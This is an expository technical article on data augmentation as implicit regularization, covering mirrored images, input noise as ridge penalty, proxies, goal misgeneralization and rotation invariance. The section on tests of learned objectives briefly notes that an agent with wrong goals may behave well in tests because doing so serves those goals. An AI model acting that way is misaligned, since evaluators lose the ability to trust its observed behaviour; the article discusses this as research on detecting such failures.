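# Data augmentation as an implicit constraint on learned objectives

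## What augmentation asks of a model, and what counts as a learned objective

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training examples alongside the originals. Engineers might add rotated or mirrored photos when training an image classifier, and reworded sentences, or pairs of sentences edited so that the correct label flips, when training a language model. The labels on the copies stay the same or change by a known rule. Engineers mostly do this to get better accuracy out of limited data, but the copies also encode an assumption that whatever the alteration changed should not affect the correct output, or should affect it in one particular way. How strongly training enforces this assumption varies a great deal. In some settings the copies have the same effect as an extra term in the training objective, and in a few they rule out every solution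 that responds to the alteration. Often they determine the model's outputs on inputs like the copies and constrain little else about the model.

### Training on a photo and its mirror image

Ordinary supervised training starts from $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a model $f$ whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, determine its outputs. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how far an output is from the label. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small:

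$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. It depends on $f$ only at $n$ points. *mixup* (2017), a paper on a popular kind of augmentation, starts from this weakness.

Now mirror a photo of a dog. It is still a photo of a dog. Write $gx$ for the altered copy, with $g$ drawn from some set of alterations. The augmented risk, as Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, define it, averages the loss over all the copies of each example:

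$$\hat R^{\circ}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\ell(f(g x_i), y_i)\big].$$

Mirroring gives only two versions of each photo, so the expectation is a plain average of two losses. Rotation by any angle gives infinitely many, so training software uses a few random ones.

Every copy keeps the label $y_i$, which assumes that the transformation doesn't change the correct label, and the designer has to make sure this holds. A large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Mirroring is harmless for most object recognition, but *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) warns that it can be unsafe for digits and text.

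With squared loss it is easy to see what the augmented risk demands. Let $a = f(x)$ be the output for the photo and $b$ the output for its mirror image. Then

$$\tfrac12\big[(a-y)^2 + (b-y)^2\big] = \Big(\tfrac{a+b}{2} - y\Big)^2 + \Big(\tfrac{a-b}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

The squared half-difference at the end is zero only when the photo and its mirror image get the same output. This property is called invariance, and the augmented loss favors it even though no one explicitly added a term for it. But the term applies only to this photo, and a model can reach zero loss on every training photo and its mirror image and still treat a new photo differently from its reflection. Lyle and colleagues state that augmentation minimizes a symmetrized risk, which is different from finding a symmetric function, and that in general the learned function will not be invariant.

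### Penalties and constraints

A penalty is a term that increases the loss for some solutions but does not rule them out. A constraint is a condition that every solution reached by training must satisfy. A toy version of the mirror example shows the difference.

Suppose a photo has two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ on the left and $x_2$ on the right, and the model outputs a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Mirroring swaps the pixels, so the model is invariant on every possible input exactly when $w_1 = w_2$. One training photo has pixels $(1, 0)$ and a target score of 3, and the other has pixels $(0, 1)$ and a target score of 1. They are mirror images, so if mirroring does not matter, at least one target is wrong. Plain training fits both and ends at weights $(3, 1)$. Adding a penalty $\lambda(w_1-w_2)^2$ to the average squared loss shrinks the gap between the weights to $2/(1+4\lambda)$, which is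 0.4 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.05 at $\lambda = 10$, but never reaches zero at any finite $\lambda$. Imposing $w_1 = w_2$ as a constraint gives weights $(2, 2)$.

In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) prove a general version of this for stacks of linear layers. The penalized solution reaches the constrained one only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

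Augmentation also gives $(2, 2)$ in the toy case, which is a little surprising because the invariance term in the augmented loss has a fixed, finite weight. It does so because the mirrored copies cancel the evidence for asymmetry. Each photo now appears once with a score of 3 and once with a score of 1, so the data no longer favor unequal model weights, and even a weak invariance term is enough to make them equal. This depends on the model being able to adjust its average response and its asymmetry separately. A linear model can do this, but a nonlinear network of limited size may not be able to, and then accuracy on one photo can require some asymmetry on another.

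Replacing a constraint with a penalty can also fail for every choice of weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that the replacement is sound for convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with no separate valleys), provided one knows the right weight, but neural-network training is not convex. Their counterexample is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, but no value of $c$ gives this solution when a penalty $c \sin x$ replaces the constraint. For any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint. For any $c$ above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary.

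Ramirez and colleagues also concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data need not hold on new data. This matters a lot for invariance, because "constraint" can mean two conditions. The stronger is $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every possible input, which designers can guarantee by building it into the architecture. The weaker is the same equation for the training inputs only, and even satisfying it perfectly does not guarantee invariance on other inputs. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) uses the weaker form and presents augmentation as an easier alternative to enforcing it.

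### Explicit and implicit regularization

Regularization loosely means anything that keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training examples. It is explicit when it is a term in the loss, like $\lambda(w_1-w_2)^2$ above, and implicit when it comes from the data or the training procedure.

The standard example of the implicit kind involves gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the two-pixel model is trained on a single photo with brightness 1 on both sides and a score of 2, any weights that sum to 2 fit it perfectly, including $(2, 0)$ and $(5, -3)$. Gradient descent started from $(0, 0)$ always changes both weights by the same amount, so it stops at $(1, 1)$, the perfect fit with the smallest weights. That solution happens to be mirror-invariant, even though training used no mirrored copy and no penalty. If gradient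 descent starts from $(2, 0)$ instead, the weights never change, because the loss is already zero.

Researchers disagree about whether augmentation is explicit or implicit regularization. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, reserve "explicit" for techniques designed solely to constrain a model's effective capacity, roughly the range of functions it can fit. Augmentation is implicit by that definition, and they object to an influential 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues that counted it as explicit. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also classes it as implicit, because it acts on the data rather than the parameters. It is implicit by the simpler criterion used here too, which is whether a method adds a term to the loss. The distinction matters little, though, because the squared-loss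 identity above turns an implicit effect into an explicit term just by rearranging a sum.

### Learned objectives and surface behavior

A learned objective is what a trained system acts to achieve, or gives a high score, including on inputs unlike its training data. Surface behavior is output that matches the intended output on inputs like the training data, regardless of what mechanism produces it.

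If every dog in the training photos faces left and sits on grass, and every cat faces right and sits on carpet, a classifier could label them all correctly by responding to the animal's anatomy, the direction it faces, or the background. Direction and background are proxies because they agree with the intended objective in training but can differ from it elsewhere. Adding mirrored copies with unchanged labels rules out the direction proxy, since the data now includes right-facing dogs labeled "dog". Each of these images is a distinguishing example, one on which the intended objective and a proxy call for different outputs. Mirroring doesn't rule out the background proxy, however many copies are added, because the dogs are still on grass and the cats are still on carpet. An augmentation counts against a proxy only if it breaks the link between that proxy and the label.

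The same split appears in agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended objective, the reward used in training, from the behavioral objective, what the agent appears to optimize once its environment changes. In their best-known example, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the end of the game level and ignored the coin.

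More careful training on the same data can't fix this, because training compares candidate rules only through their losses on the training examples. If two rules give identical outputs on all of those examples, every risk computed from them, plain or augmented, is also identical. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this formally for agents. It defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if, under every training distribution, both goals have the same set of optimal policies. Its lemma says that if a training method may output any agent that performs optimally in such an environment, it may output one that pursues the wrong goal outside it, even when the two goals diverge badly there. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the goals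 that would make the agent's actions in training the best ones available. Examples that distinguish between these goals shrink the set, but not necessarily to a single goal.

The word "may" matters in the lemma because the architecture and learning algorithm favor some of the rules that fit the data over others. Langosco and colleagues expect the favored rules to be the ones that are easier to learn, which is a problem if grass is easier to learn than anatomy but helps if anatomy is easier.

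This bias can outweigh even data that distinguish a proxy from the intended objective. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) draws on singular learning theory, a Bayesian account of models like neural networks. After $n$ examples, the Bayesian posterior favors the solution with the lowest value of roughly $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $L$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is its complexity (not the penalty weight above). If a proxy's loss is higher by 0.01 but its complexity is lower by 5, then to leading order the posterior favors the proxy until about 4,200 examples. The theorem concerns Bayesian inference, and it is only a hypothesis that gradient descent behaves similarly, but it is a reason to ask how many distinguishing examples a dataset has, not only whether it has any.

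None of this requires a model to want anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behavior as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well in the given setting, with no internal representation or desire needed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a more demanding notion, in which goals are represented inside the network. Only the looser notion makes sense for a dog classifier. The choice is less clear for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that one can guess that animals are driven to feed, flee, fight and mate. Which drives a language model has, if any, is contested.

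### Four tests

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. Researchers instead have partial tests, four of which are relevant to augmentation.

A model trained on mirrored photos can be tested on alterations it never trained on, such as tilted photos or mirrored drawings. If accuracy collapses, the model learned about the particular copies it trained on and little about orientation in general. However, failing to recognize a tilted dog may reflect a lack of ability rather than a different objective. Success is also weak evidence, because the grass rule works as well on tilted photos as on mirrored ones.

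A model's learned objective can be tested with inputs on which the intended objective and a proxy call for different answers. If the classifier labels a dog on carpet "cat", it has given the background more weight than the anatomy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this idea to games, using "distinguishing levels" on which the true goal and the proxy call for different play. It also measures performance on ordinary levels, to confirm that the agent has the skill, and how well the agent scores on the proxy goal. This is probably the most informative test of behavior, but someone has to think of the proxy first, so a classifier that passes on carpet may still depend on collars. Even when a model fails, it may be unclear which proxy it learned, since behavior that fits one proxy often fits others.

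Both of these tests have a limit, which Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Even if an agent is competent and has accurate beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the observed environment, its behavior there lets us only partly predict what it will do elsewhere. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything observed so far but favor opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Observation can sometimes rule out a decision, but in this case both treatments remain possible. Arghal and colleagues mention a further worry about capable agents, which is that a system with the wrong goals may behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals.

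One test is whether augmentation's effect persists under further training. A researcher could take the classifier trained on mirrored photos, train it briefly on unmirrored ones in which all the dogs face left again, and check whether the direction rule returns. This test has no standard protocol. Its closest foundation is a provisional definition of capability from Shah and colleagues: a model is capable of a task if it can be tuned to perform the task well quickly, relative to learning it from scratch. By that measure, if the direction rule returns much faster than a fresh model would learn it, augmentation had suppressed the rule without removing it. The comparison with a fresh model is essential because enough training can install almost any behavior. Durability doesn't show that the model learned the right objective, since the grass rule might be very durable too.

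Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for looking inside the model because two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their answers in different ways. The simplest measurement compares a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, for a photo and its mirror image. If the activations match at some layer, and everything afterwards depends only on that layer, the outputs for the photo and its mirror image must match too. Researchers can also train a small model, called a probe, to read some quantity from the activations, such as the presence of grass. Arghal and colleagues use probes to compare an agent's actions with its internal representation of its surroundings as well as with the facts, which helps to separate a mistaken belief from a different aim. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and a classifier can register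 grass without using it. To test whether the classifier uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations that encode grass and see whether the answer changes. Even then, the result covers only the inputs the researcher tried.

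## Adding noise to inputs: when augmentation equals a penalty

Adding a small random number to each input while keeping the label is one of the simplest forms of data augmentation, and one of the best understood theoretically. In linear regression, training on noisy copies has exactly the same effect as penalizing large weights, so we can calculate how much a given amount of noise changes the model and how much of its dependence on a proxy remains.

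### Noise in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ with a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. Suppose each noisy copy of an example is $x + \xi$. The noise $\xi$ is independent of the example, has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature, and is uncorrelated between features. The squared error on one copy is

$$(w\cdot x + w\cdot\xi - y)^2 = (w\cdot x - y)^2 + 2(w\cdot x - y)(w\cdot\xi) + (w\cdot\xi)^2 .$$

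Now average over the noise. The first term contains no noise, so it stays as it is. The middle term vanishes because $w\cdot\xi$ averages to zero. The last term expands into products $w_i w_j \xi_i \xi_j$. Those with $i \neq j$ average to zero, and those with $i = j$ average to $\sigma^2 w_i^2$. Averaging over the $n$ training examples then gives

$$\hat R^{\circ}(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2 .$$

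The right-hand side is the objective of ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes the squared weights. The derivation uses no approximation, so it holds for large noise as well as small, and the noise need not be Gaussian. The penalty arises because a large weight amplifies the noise in its feature, which makes the predictions on the noisy copies worse.

Like the penalty in the two-pixel example, this one shrinks weights without removing them. If $y = 3x$ for a single feature of variance 1, the best weight under noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is $3/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 1.5 at $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 0.3 at $\sigma^2 = 9$.

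The equivalence also assumes an average over all possible noise. A real dataset may contain only a few fixed copies of each example, which are a poor substitute for the penalty. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, compared fixed copies with the full average in simulations with 128 features. Ordinary least squares has a spike in test error when the number of examples is close to the number of features. With $k$ fixed copies per example, the spike moved to about $128/k$ examples, as if the copies were new data. It almost disappeared once $k$ exceeded 8, and the fully averaged objective had no spike.

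### Small noise in neural networks

A neural network $f$ is nonlinear, so noise in its input does more than add $w\cdot\xi$ to its output. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, dealt with this by assuming that the noise is small and expanding the output around the original input:

$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}.$$

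Squaring the error and averaging over the noise, as before, leaves the original squared error plus

$$\sigma^2\left[\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 + (f(x)-y)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\right].$$

The first sum measures how sensitive the output is to each input. The second involves curvature and is awkward, because it can be negative and has no lower limit. (Bishop prints it with an extra factor of ½, which looks like a slip but does not affect the argument.)

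Bishop's main result is that the curvature term is negligible at the minimum. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the best $f(x)$ differs from the average label at $x$ by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. Individual errors $f(x)-y$ may be large, but their average at each $x$ is of order $\sigma^2$, and the additional factor $\sigma^2$ in front makes the term negligible. This leaves a penalty on the squared slopes, averaged over the data. Training with noise and training with this penalty reach the same minimum to order $\sigma^2$, although the two objectives differ elsewhere. For a linear model the slopes are the weights, so the penalty again gives ridge regression.

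The expansion fails for larger noise. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) describes the effective target as the original one convolved with the noise distribution. Each value is replaced by a weighted average of nearby values, so a sharp step becomes a ramp. For many kinds of noise this is roughly the same as a smoothness penalty, but training with noise needs many more presentations of the examples to average out the noise.

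A more serious limit is that the penalty applies only at the training inputs, as with mirrored photos. A very flexible network can therefore be flat around each training input and still respond strongly to inputs elsewhere. A linear model can't do this because its slopes are the same everywhere, so adding noise in linear regression changes the response to unfamiliar inputs only because the model is linear.

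Small noise also does little to reduce a classifier's sensitivity where it is already confident, including where that confidence comes from a proxy. Bishop repeats the analysis for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and finds that the penalty divides each squared slope of the predicted probability $f$ by $f(1-f)$. If the network computes $f$ by passing a score $a$ through the S-shaped logistic function, this is equivalent to multiplying each squared slope of $a$ by $f(1-f)$. That factor is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident.

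### The alteration determines the penalty

Independent noise penalizes all weights equally. Lin and colleagues show that other alterations lead to other penalties. Suppose the copies $g(x)$ of an example have $x$ as their mean, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the copies around their example, averaged over the training set. The same algebra gives

$$\hat R^{\circ}(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + w^\top C\, w .$$

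The new term is the variance of the model's output across copies of the same example. Independent noise has covariance $C = \sigma^2 I$. Correlated noise can have any covariance matrix, so a designer can choose which combinations of features to penalize.

Random masking sets each feature to zero with probability $\beta$ and divides the surviving features by $1-\beta$ to preserve the mean. The resulting penalty multiplies $w_j^2$ by $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the mean square of feature $j$. Unlike the penalty from noise of a fixed size, this penalty does not depend on the feature's units. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, cutout, which erases a block of adjacent features such as a patch of an image, has about the same test error as masking the same fraction of features at random.

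If an alteration shifts the mean of the inputs, as masking without rescaling does, the training inputs also differ systematically from the test inputs. This adds error, mostly in regression.

### A proxy that predicts better than the intended feature

A designer who suspects a particular proxy can add noise to that feature alone. A two-feature example shows how much this achieves.

Let the target $y$ have mean zero and variance 1. The intended feature $x_1$ is $y$ plus independent measurement noise of variance 1. The proxy $x_2$ equals $y$ exactly in training, although it may not do so later. With unlimited data, plain regression puts all its weight on $x_2$. Now the designer adds noise of variance $s$ to $x_2$ in every copy and keeps $x_1$ and the label. The augmented risk is

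$$(w_1+w_2-1)^2 + w_1^2 + s\,w_2^2 .$$

The $w_1^2$ comes from the real measurement noise in $x_1$, and the $s\,w_2^2$ comes from the artificial noise in $x_2$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives $w_1 = s\,w_2$, and then

$$w_1 = \frac{s}{1+2s}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1}{1+2s}.$$

The table lists the weights and two mean squared errors on inputs without artificial noise. The first error assumes that the proxy still equals $y$, and the second assumes that the proxy has become unrelated to $y$ but kept its variance of 1. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

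| Noise variance $s$ | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Error while the proxy holds | Error once it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.06 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| no limit | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ratio of the weights is the ratio of the noise in the two features. At $s = 1$ the features are equally noisy and get equal weight. The proxy keeps some weight at every finite $s$, and each reduction in that weight lowers accuracy on data where the proxy still works.

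The remaining weight matters if something can exploit it, for example if the output is a score that another system is trying to increase. At $s = 4$, that system could still raise the score by one unit by increasing the proxy $x_2$ by 9. To remove the weight entirely, the designer could replace $x_2$ in every copy with an unrelated random value and train on the copies alone, which has the same effect as unlimited noise.

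The result is very different if $x_1$ also equals $y$ exactly. The $w_1^2$ term then disappears, and without augmentation every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent from zero would stop at $(1/2, 1/2)$. With any $s$ above zero, the only minimum is $(1, 0)$, because that solution has no error and no penalty. A smaller $s$ doesn't move this minimum, but it makes training take longer to reach it. At $s = 0.001$, gradient descent shifts weight from $w_2$ to $w_1$ about 4,000 times more slowly than it brings their sum to 1, so a short run could stop near $(1/2, 1/2)$.

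When a proxy and the intended feature predict equally well, even very weak augmentation therefore determines which one the model learns. When the proxy predicts better, augmentation only produces a trade-off.

When a model has more features than training examples, many sets of weights typically fit the data perfectly. Lin and colleagues show that as an augmentation becomes weaker, the solution approaches the perfect fit with the smallest augmentation penalty, which need not be the one with the smallest weights. In their experiments, even very weak masking led to a different test error from ordinary least squares. A tiny amount of augmentation can therefore influence which solution training finds when more than one fits the data perfectly.

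### Why regression suffers more than classification

Statisticians split a model's test error into bias and variance. If the same kind of model were trained on many different samples of data, bias would be the error of the average model, and variance would be the additional error from differences between the individual models. Lin and colleagues conclude that any random augmentation of the kind they study reduces variance but can increase bias.

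Rescaling the features turns the penalty $w^\top C w$ into an ordinary ridge penalty. After this rescaling, augmentation adds ridge regularization and also changes the spectrum of the data, meaning the list of variances along the data's main directions.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 100 and 1, and there is plenty of data. Adding noise of variance 1 multiplies the first weight by 100/101 and the second by 1/2, so the strong feature's weight barely changes. Masking half the entries multiplies both weights by 1/2. Rescaling both features to variance 1 removes the difference between the strong and weak directions.

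Overparameterized regression has more weights than training examples. A few hundred examples cannot determine thousands of weights unless most of the signal lies in a few strong directions. If masking makes all directions equally strong, the estimated weights come out much too small. In Lin and colleagues' bounds, masking less can control this bias when examples greatly outnumber features, but not in the reverse case. Averaging over symmetries such as rotations can cause the same problem in overparameterized models.

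Classification is more forgiving because only the sign of the output counts. Halving every weight leaves a regression with a quarter of the signal's variance as error, but does not change a single classification. For Gaussian data with one relevant feature, the probability of a classification error is

$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\text{survival}}{\text{contamination}},$$

where survival measures the weight left on the relevant feature and contamination the weight on all the others. Shrinking both by the same factor has no effect. If they are equal the error is 25%, and if survival is ten times larger it is about 3%.

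Lin and colleagues prove an extreme case for data whose variances decay geometrically. If the noise first grows without limit and the amount of data then does too, the classification error goes to 0 while the regression error goes to 1, the same as always predicting zero. High accuracy under heavy augmentation is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier's scores are right, which matters whenever a model's scores are used for more than their sign.

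Better-targeted alterations can avoid much of the harm. Masking irrelevant features more often than relevant ones reduces the bias, but the designer has to know which features are relevant. If the relevant features are masked more often, the bound on the bias is no better than for a model that always predicts zero. Lin and colleagues also designed an augmentation that rotates each input in randomly chosen planes. In the overparameterized case, it has about the same bias as least squares and variance no higher than that of ridge regression.

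### Other losses and nonlinear features

Noise leaves the average input unchanged, but blurring or rotating a photo does not. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, analyze such alterations for kernel classifiers, which apply a linear model $w\cdot\phi(x)$ to fixed, possibly nonlinear features $\phi(x)$. Let $t$ be a random copy of $x_i$ and let $\psi(x_i)$ be the average of $\phi(t)$ over the copies. If the alterations don't change the features much, a second-order expansion gives

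$$\hat R^{\circ}(w) \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(w\cdot\psi(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \tfrac12\,\ell''\big(w\cdot\psi(x_i)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big(w\cdot\phi(t)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss of a model that uses the averaged features. The second penalizes variation in the output across copies, weighted by the curvature of the loss, $\ell''$. For squared and logistic loss, this weight doesn't depend on the label.

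For squared loss, $\ell'' = 2$ and the formula is exact. The mirror-image identity is a special case with two copies, where the variance is the squared half-difference. Zero-mean noise on plain linear features is another special case, where averaging changes nothing and only the variance penalty is left.

Dao and colleagues tested the expansion on handwritten digits and small photos, using rotation, cropping and blurring as augmentations. On the digits, training on both the averaging term and the variance penalty gave predictions close to those from real augmentation. Leaving out the averaging term produced 6 to 9 times as much disagreement. With LeNet, a small convolutional network, the averaging term alone gave nearly the same result as no augmentation, so the variance penalty may account for most of the effect of augmentation when a network learns its own features.

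The theory does not strictly cover that case. A network can reduce the variance penalty by adjusting its final weights or by learning features that the alteration no longer affects. The second would be a deeper change. The expansion treats the features as fixed, so it can't predict which will happen.

### When correctly labeled copies raise the error

So far the harm has come from shrinking useful weights. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that augmentation can also raise the error when every label is exactly right, the model fits all the data perfectly, and the model could represent the true rule.

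In their three-feature example, suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$ and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$ with label 1. Many weights fit this example, and the training method picks the smallest, $(0,0,1)$. Augmentation then adds a copy $(1,1,0)$, whose correct label is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both are $(1/2, 1/2, 1)$, while the true weights are $(1,0,1)$. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which had been right by luck, is now wrong. If the test features are uncorrelated with mean zero and the first two have variances 1 and 10, the test error rises from 1 to 2.75.

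Augmentation acts as a constraint here because every solution must fit the copy, but it doesn't fully determine the weights. The preference for small weights determines the rest, regardless of which errors matter in the test data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the harm cannot occur if the test inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the examples and copies together determine every weight. In the example, adding a second copy $(1,0,0)$ with label 1 would give exactly the right answer. A single extra point is also safe if it lies along one of the main directions of the test data.

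They illustrate the same effect with a smooth curve fitted to a staircase. Without augmentation, a few points give a straight line that follows the overall trend. Adding nearby copies with the same labels forces the curve to be flat around each training point, which is the correct local invariance. But the smoothest curve that does this misses the staircase badly in regions with little data, where the straight line fit better.

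The paper links this to adversarial training, which adds copies with tiny changes chosen to fool the current model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.8% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. This drop in ordinary accuracy shrank with more labeled data, as the paper's explanation predicts, though this doesn't establish that the same mechanism operates in a deep network. Not all augmentation caused a drop, since random rotations and shifts slightly improved ordinary accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.1%.

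Their remedy, robust self-training, uses an ordinarily trained model to label extra unlabeled images, then trains a new model on the labeled data together with these images and their altered copies. They prove that in noise-free linear regression with unlimited unlabeled data, the new model never does worse on ordinary inputs than the original. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabeled images, the method brought ordinary accuracy back up to 91.8% and raised accuracy on attacked images to 58.5%. The original model's predictions constrain the new model where the altered copies do not. This helps where the original model was right, but it would presumably also preserve any proxy that model had learned.

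### Where the gains come from

Hernández-García and König distinguish augmentation from explicit regularization, which they define by its effect on a model's capacity, despite the equivalence with ridge regression. They argue for using augmentation instead of weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In their view, these methods reduce capacity blindly, while augmentation leaves it intact and draws on knowledge of the subject.

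The researchers trained three kinds of image classifier with and without each technique. Weight decay and dropout together improved accuracy by an average of 3.0% relative to a baseline with neither regularization nor augmentation. Light augmentation alone improved it by 8.5%, and adding weight decay and dropout reduced that gain to 7.9%. With only a tenth of the training data, models with heavier augmentation alone kept 69% of their full-data accuracy, compared with 61% when they also had weight decay and dropout. The comparison on reduced data is less convincing because the researchers did not retune the regularization for the smaller datasets, and they acknowledge that its settings adapt poorly.

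Hernández-García and König's experiments support their practical case well, but their distinction based on capacity is weaker. In linear regression, noisy copies and weight decay lead to the same solution, and neither rules out any set of weights. They cite Bishop's result to argue that weight decay is no better than the crudest augmentation, but in a nonlinear network Bishop's penalty applies to sensitivity to the inputs, which is different from weight decay. Their claim that a well-chosen alteration concentrates the penalty on irrelevant variation fits the theory best.

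Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, derive a formula for the test error of networks in which training adjusts only the last layer, when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. When the model has the right features and the augmented copies are right on average, the formula matches the account above that augmentation helps if it adds variation in directions that carry little signal, and hurts if it penalizes the directions that matter.

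In practice a model's features are rarely the right ones. Morisset and colleagues simulated this by generating labels with one random network and fitting them with a different one. For augmentation, they used copies in which random noise replaced some of the inputs. Augmentation reduced the test error at every ridge strength they report, between 0.01 and 1, and nearly all the improvement came from lower variance. Bias stayed about the same until the augmentation became unrealistically strong, probably because the error from the wrong features was already much larger than any error augmentation added. They found a similar pattern when predicting the 25 central pixels of handwritten digits from the surrounding 759, where noise and masking helped most when data were scarce.

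Lower variance means the model depends less on which examples happened to be in its training set. It does not stop the model from relying on a proxy that predicts the label in every such set. In the two-feature example, data are unlimited, so variance is already zero. The entire shift of weight away from the proxy is therefore bias, and it makes predictions worse as long as the proxy still predicts the label. If most of augmentation's benefit on ordinary test data comes from lower variance, better test accuracy is little evidence that the model has stopped using a proxy.

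## Rotating and shifting images: when a trained model becomes invariant

A square image has only four versions under rotation by multiples of 90 degrees, so a training set can include them all. With random noise, the possible copies are endless and a training set can include only a sample. Under some conditions, training on all four rotations provably makes a model treat the four versions of any image alike, even if the image is unlike any in the training set. The proofs cover linear models and averages over many neural networks, but not a single nonlinear network. In experiments, a single network's invariance usually weakens on unfamiliar images, although results differ on how much.

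### Groups and orbits

Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group because combining any two gives another rotation in the set, and each can be undone by a rotation in the set. Rotations of up to 15 degrees do not form a group, since two in a row can add up to 30 degrees.

The orbit of an image is the set of versions that a group of transformations produces from it. Under quarter-turn rotations, a photo of a shoe has an orbit of four images, and starting from any of the four gives the same orbit. A model is invariant if its output is constant on every orbit. Some tasks instead need an output that transforms with the input. If a model draws an outline around the shoe, for instance, the outline should rotate with the photo. Researchers call this equivariance, and invariance is the special case in which the output does not change.

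Averaging the outputs of any model $f$ over the orbit makes it invariant. If $g$ is rotation by 90 degrees, the group average of $f$ is

$$f^\circ(x) = \tfrac14\big[f(x) + f(gx) + f(g^2x) + f(g^3x)\big].$$

Rotating $x$ only reorders the four terms. The price is running the model four times per image.

### Averaging the loss over an orbit

Augmentation averages the loss over each orbit, whereas group averaging averages the model's outputs. Lyle and colleagues credit Chen, Dobriban and Lee with the result that averaging the loss reduces variance. Suppose that all four orientations of an image are equally likely to occur in the world and have the same label. For any fixed model, the plain and augmented training losses then have the same expected value, but the augmented loss usually varies less between training sets, and never varies more.

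Suppose each image has four orientations, and a model's loss is 0 on three of them and 4 on the fourth. Its average loss is 1, and the variance across orientations is 3. A plain training set contains each image in one random orientation, so with $n$ images the measured loss has variance $3/n$. An augmented training set contains all four orientations, so the measured loss is exactly 1. In real data, some images are also harder than others, and augmentation does not reduce the variance this causes. Averaging over orientations also makes the gradients less noisy, although some of the noise returns if the software samples only a few random copies of each image.

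This result concerns how accurately training measures the loss of a given model. It does not show that the model with the lowest loss is invariant. For squared loss, the mirror-image identity extends to whole orbits:

$$\tfrac14\sum_{k=0}^{3}\big(f(g^kx)-y\big)^2 = \big(f^\circ(x)-y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_k\big(f(g^kx)\big).$$

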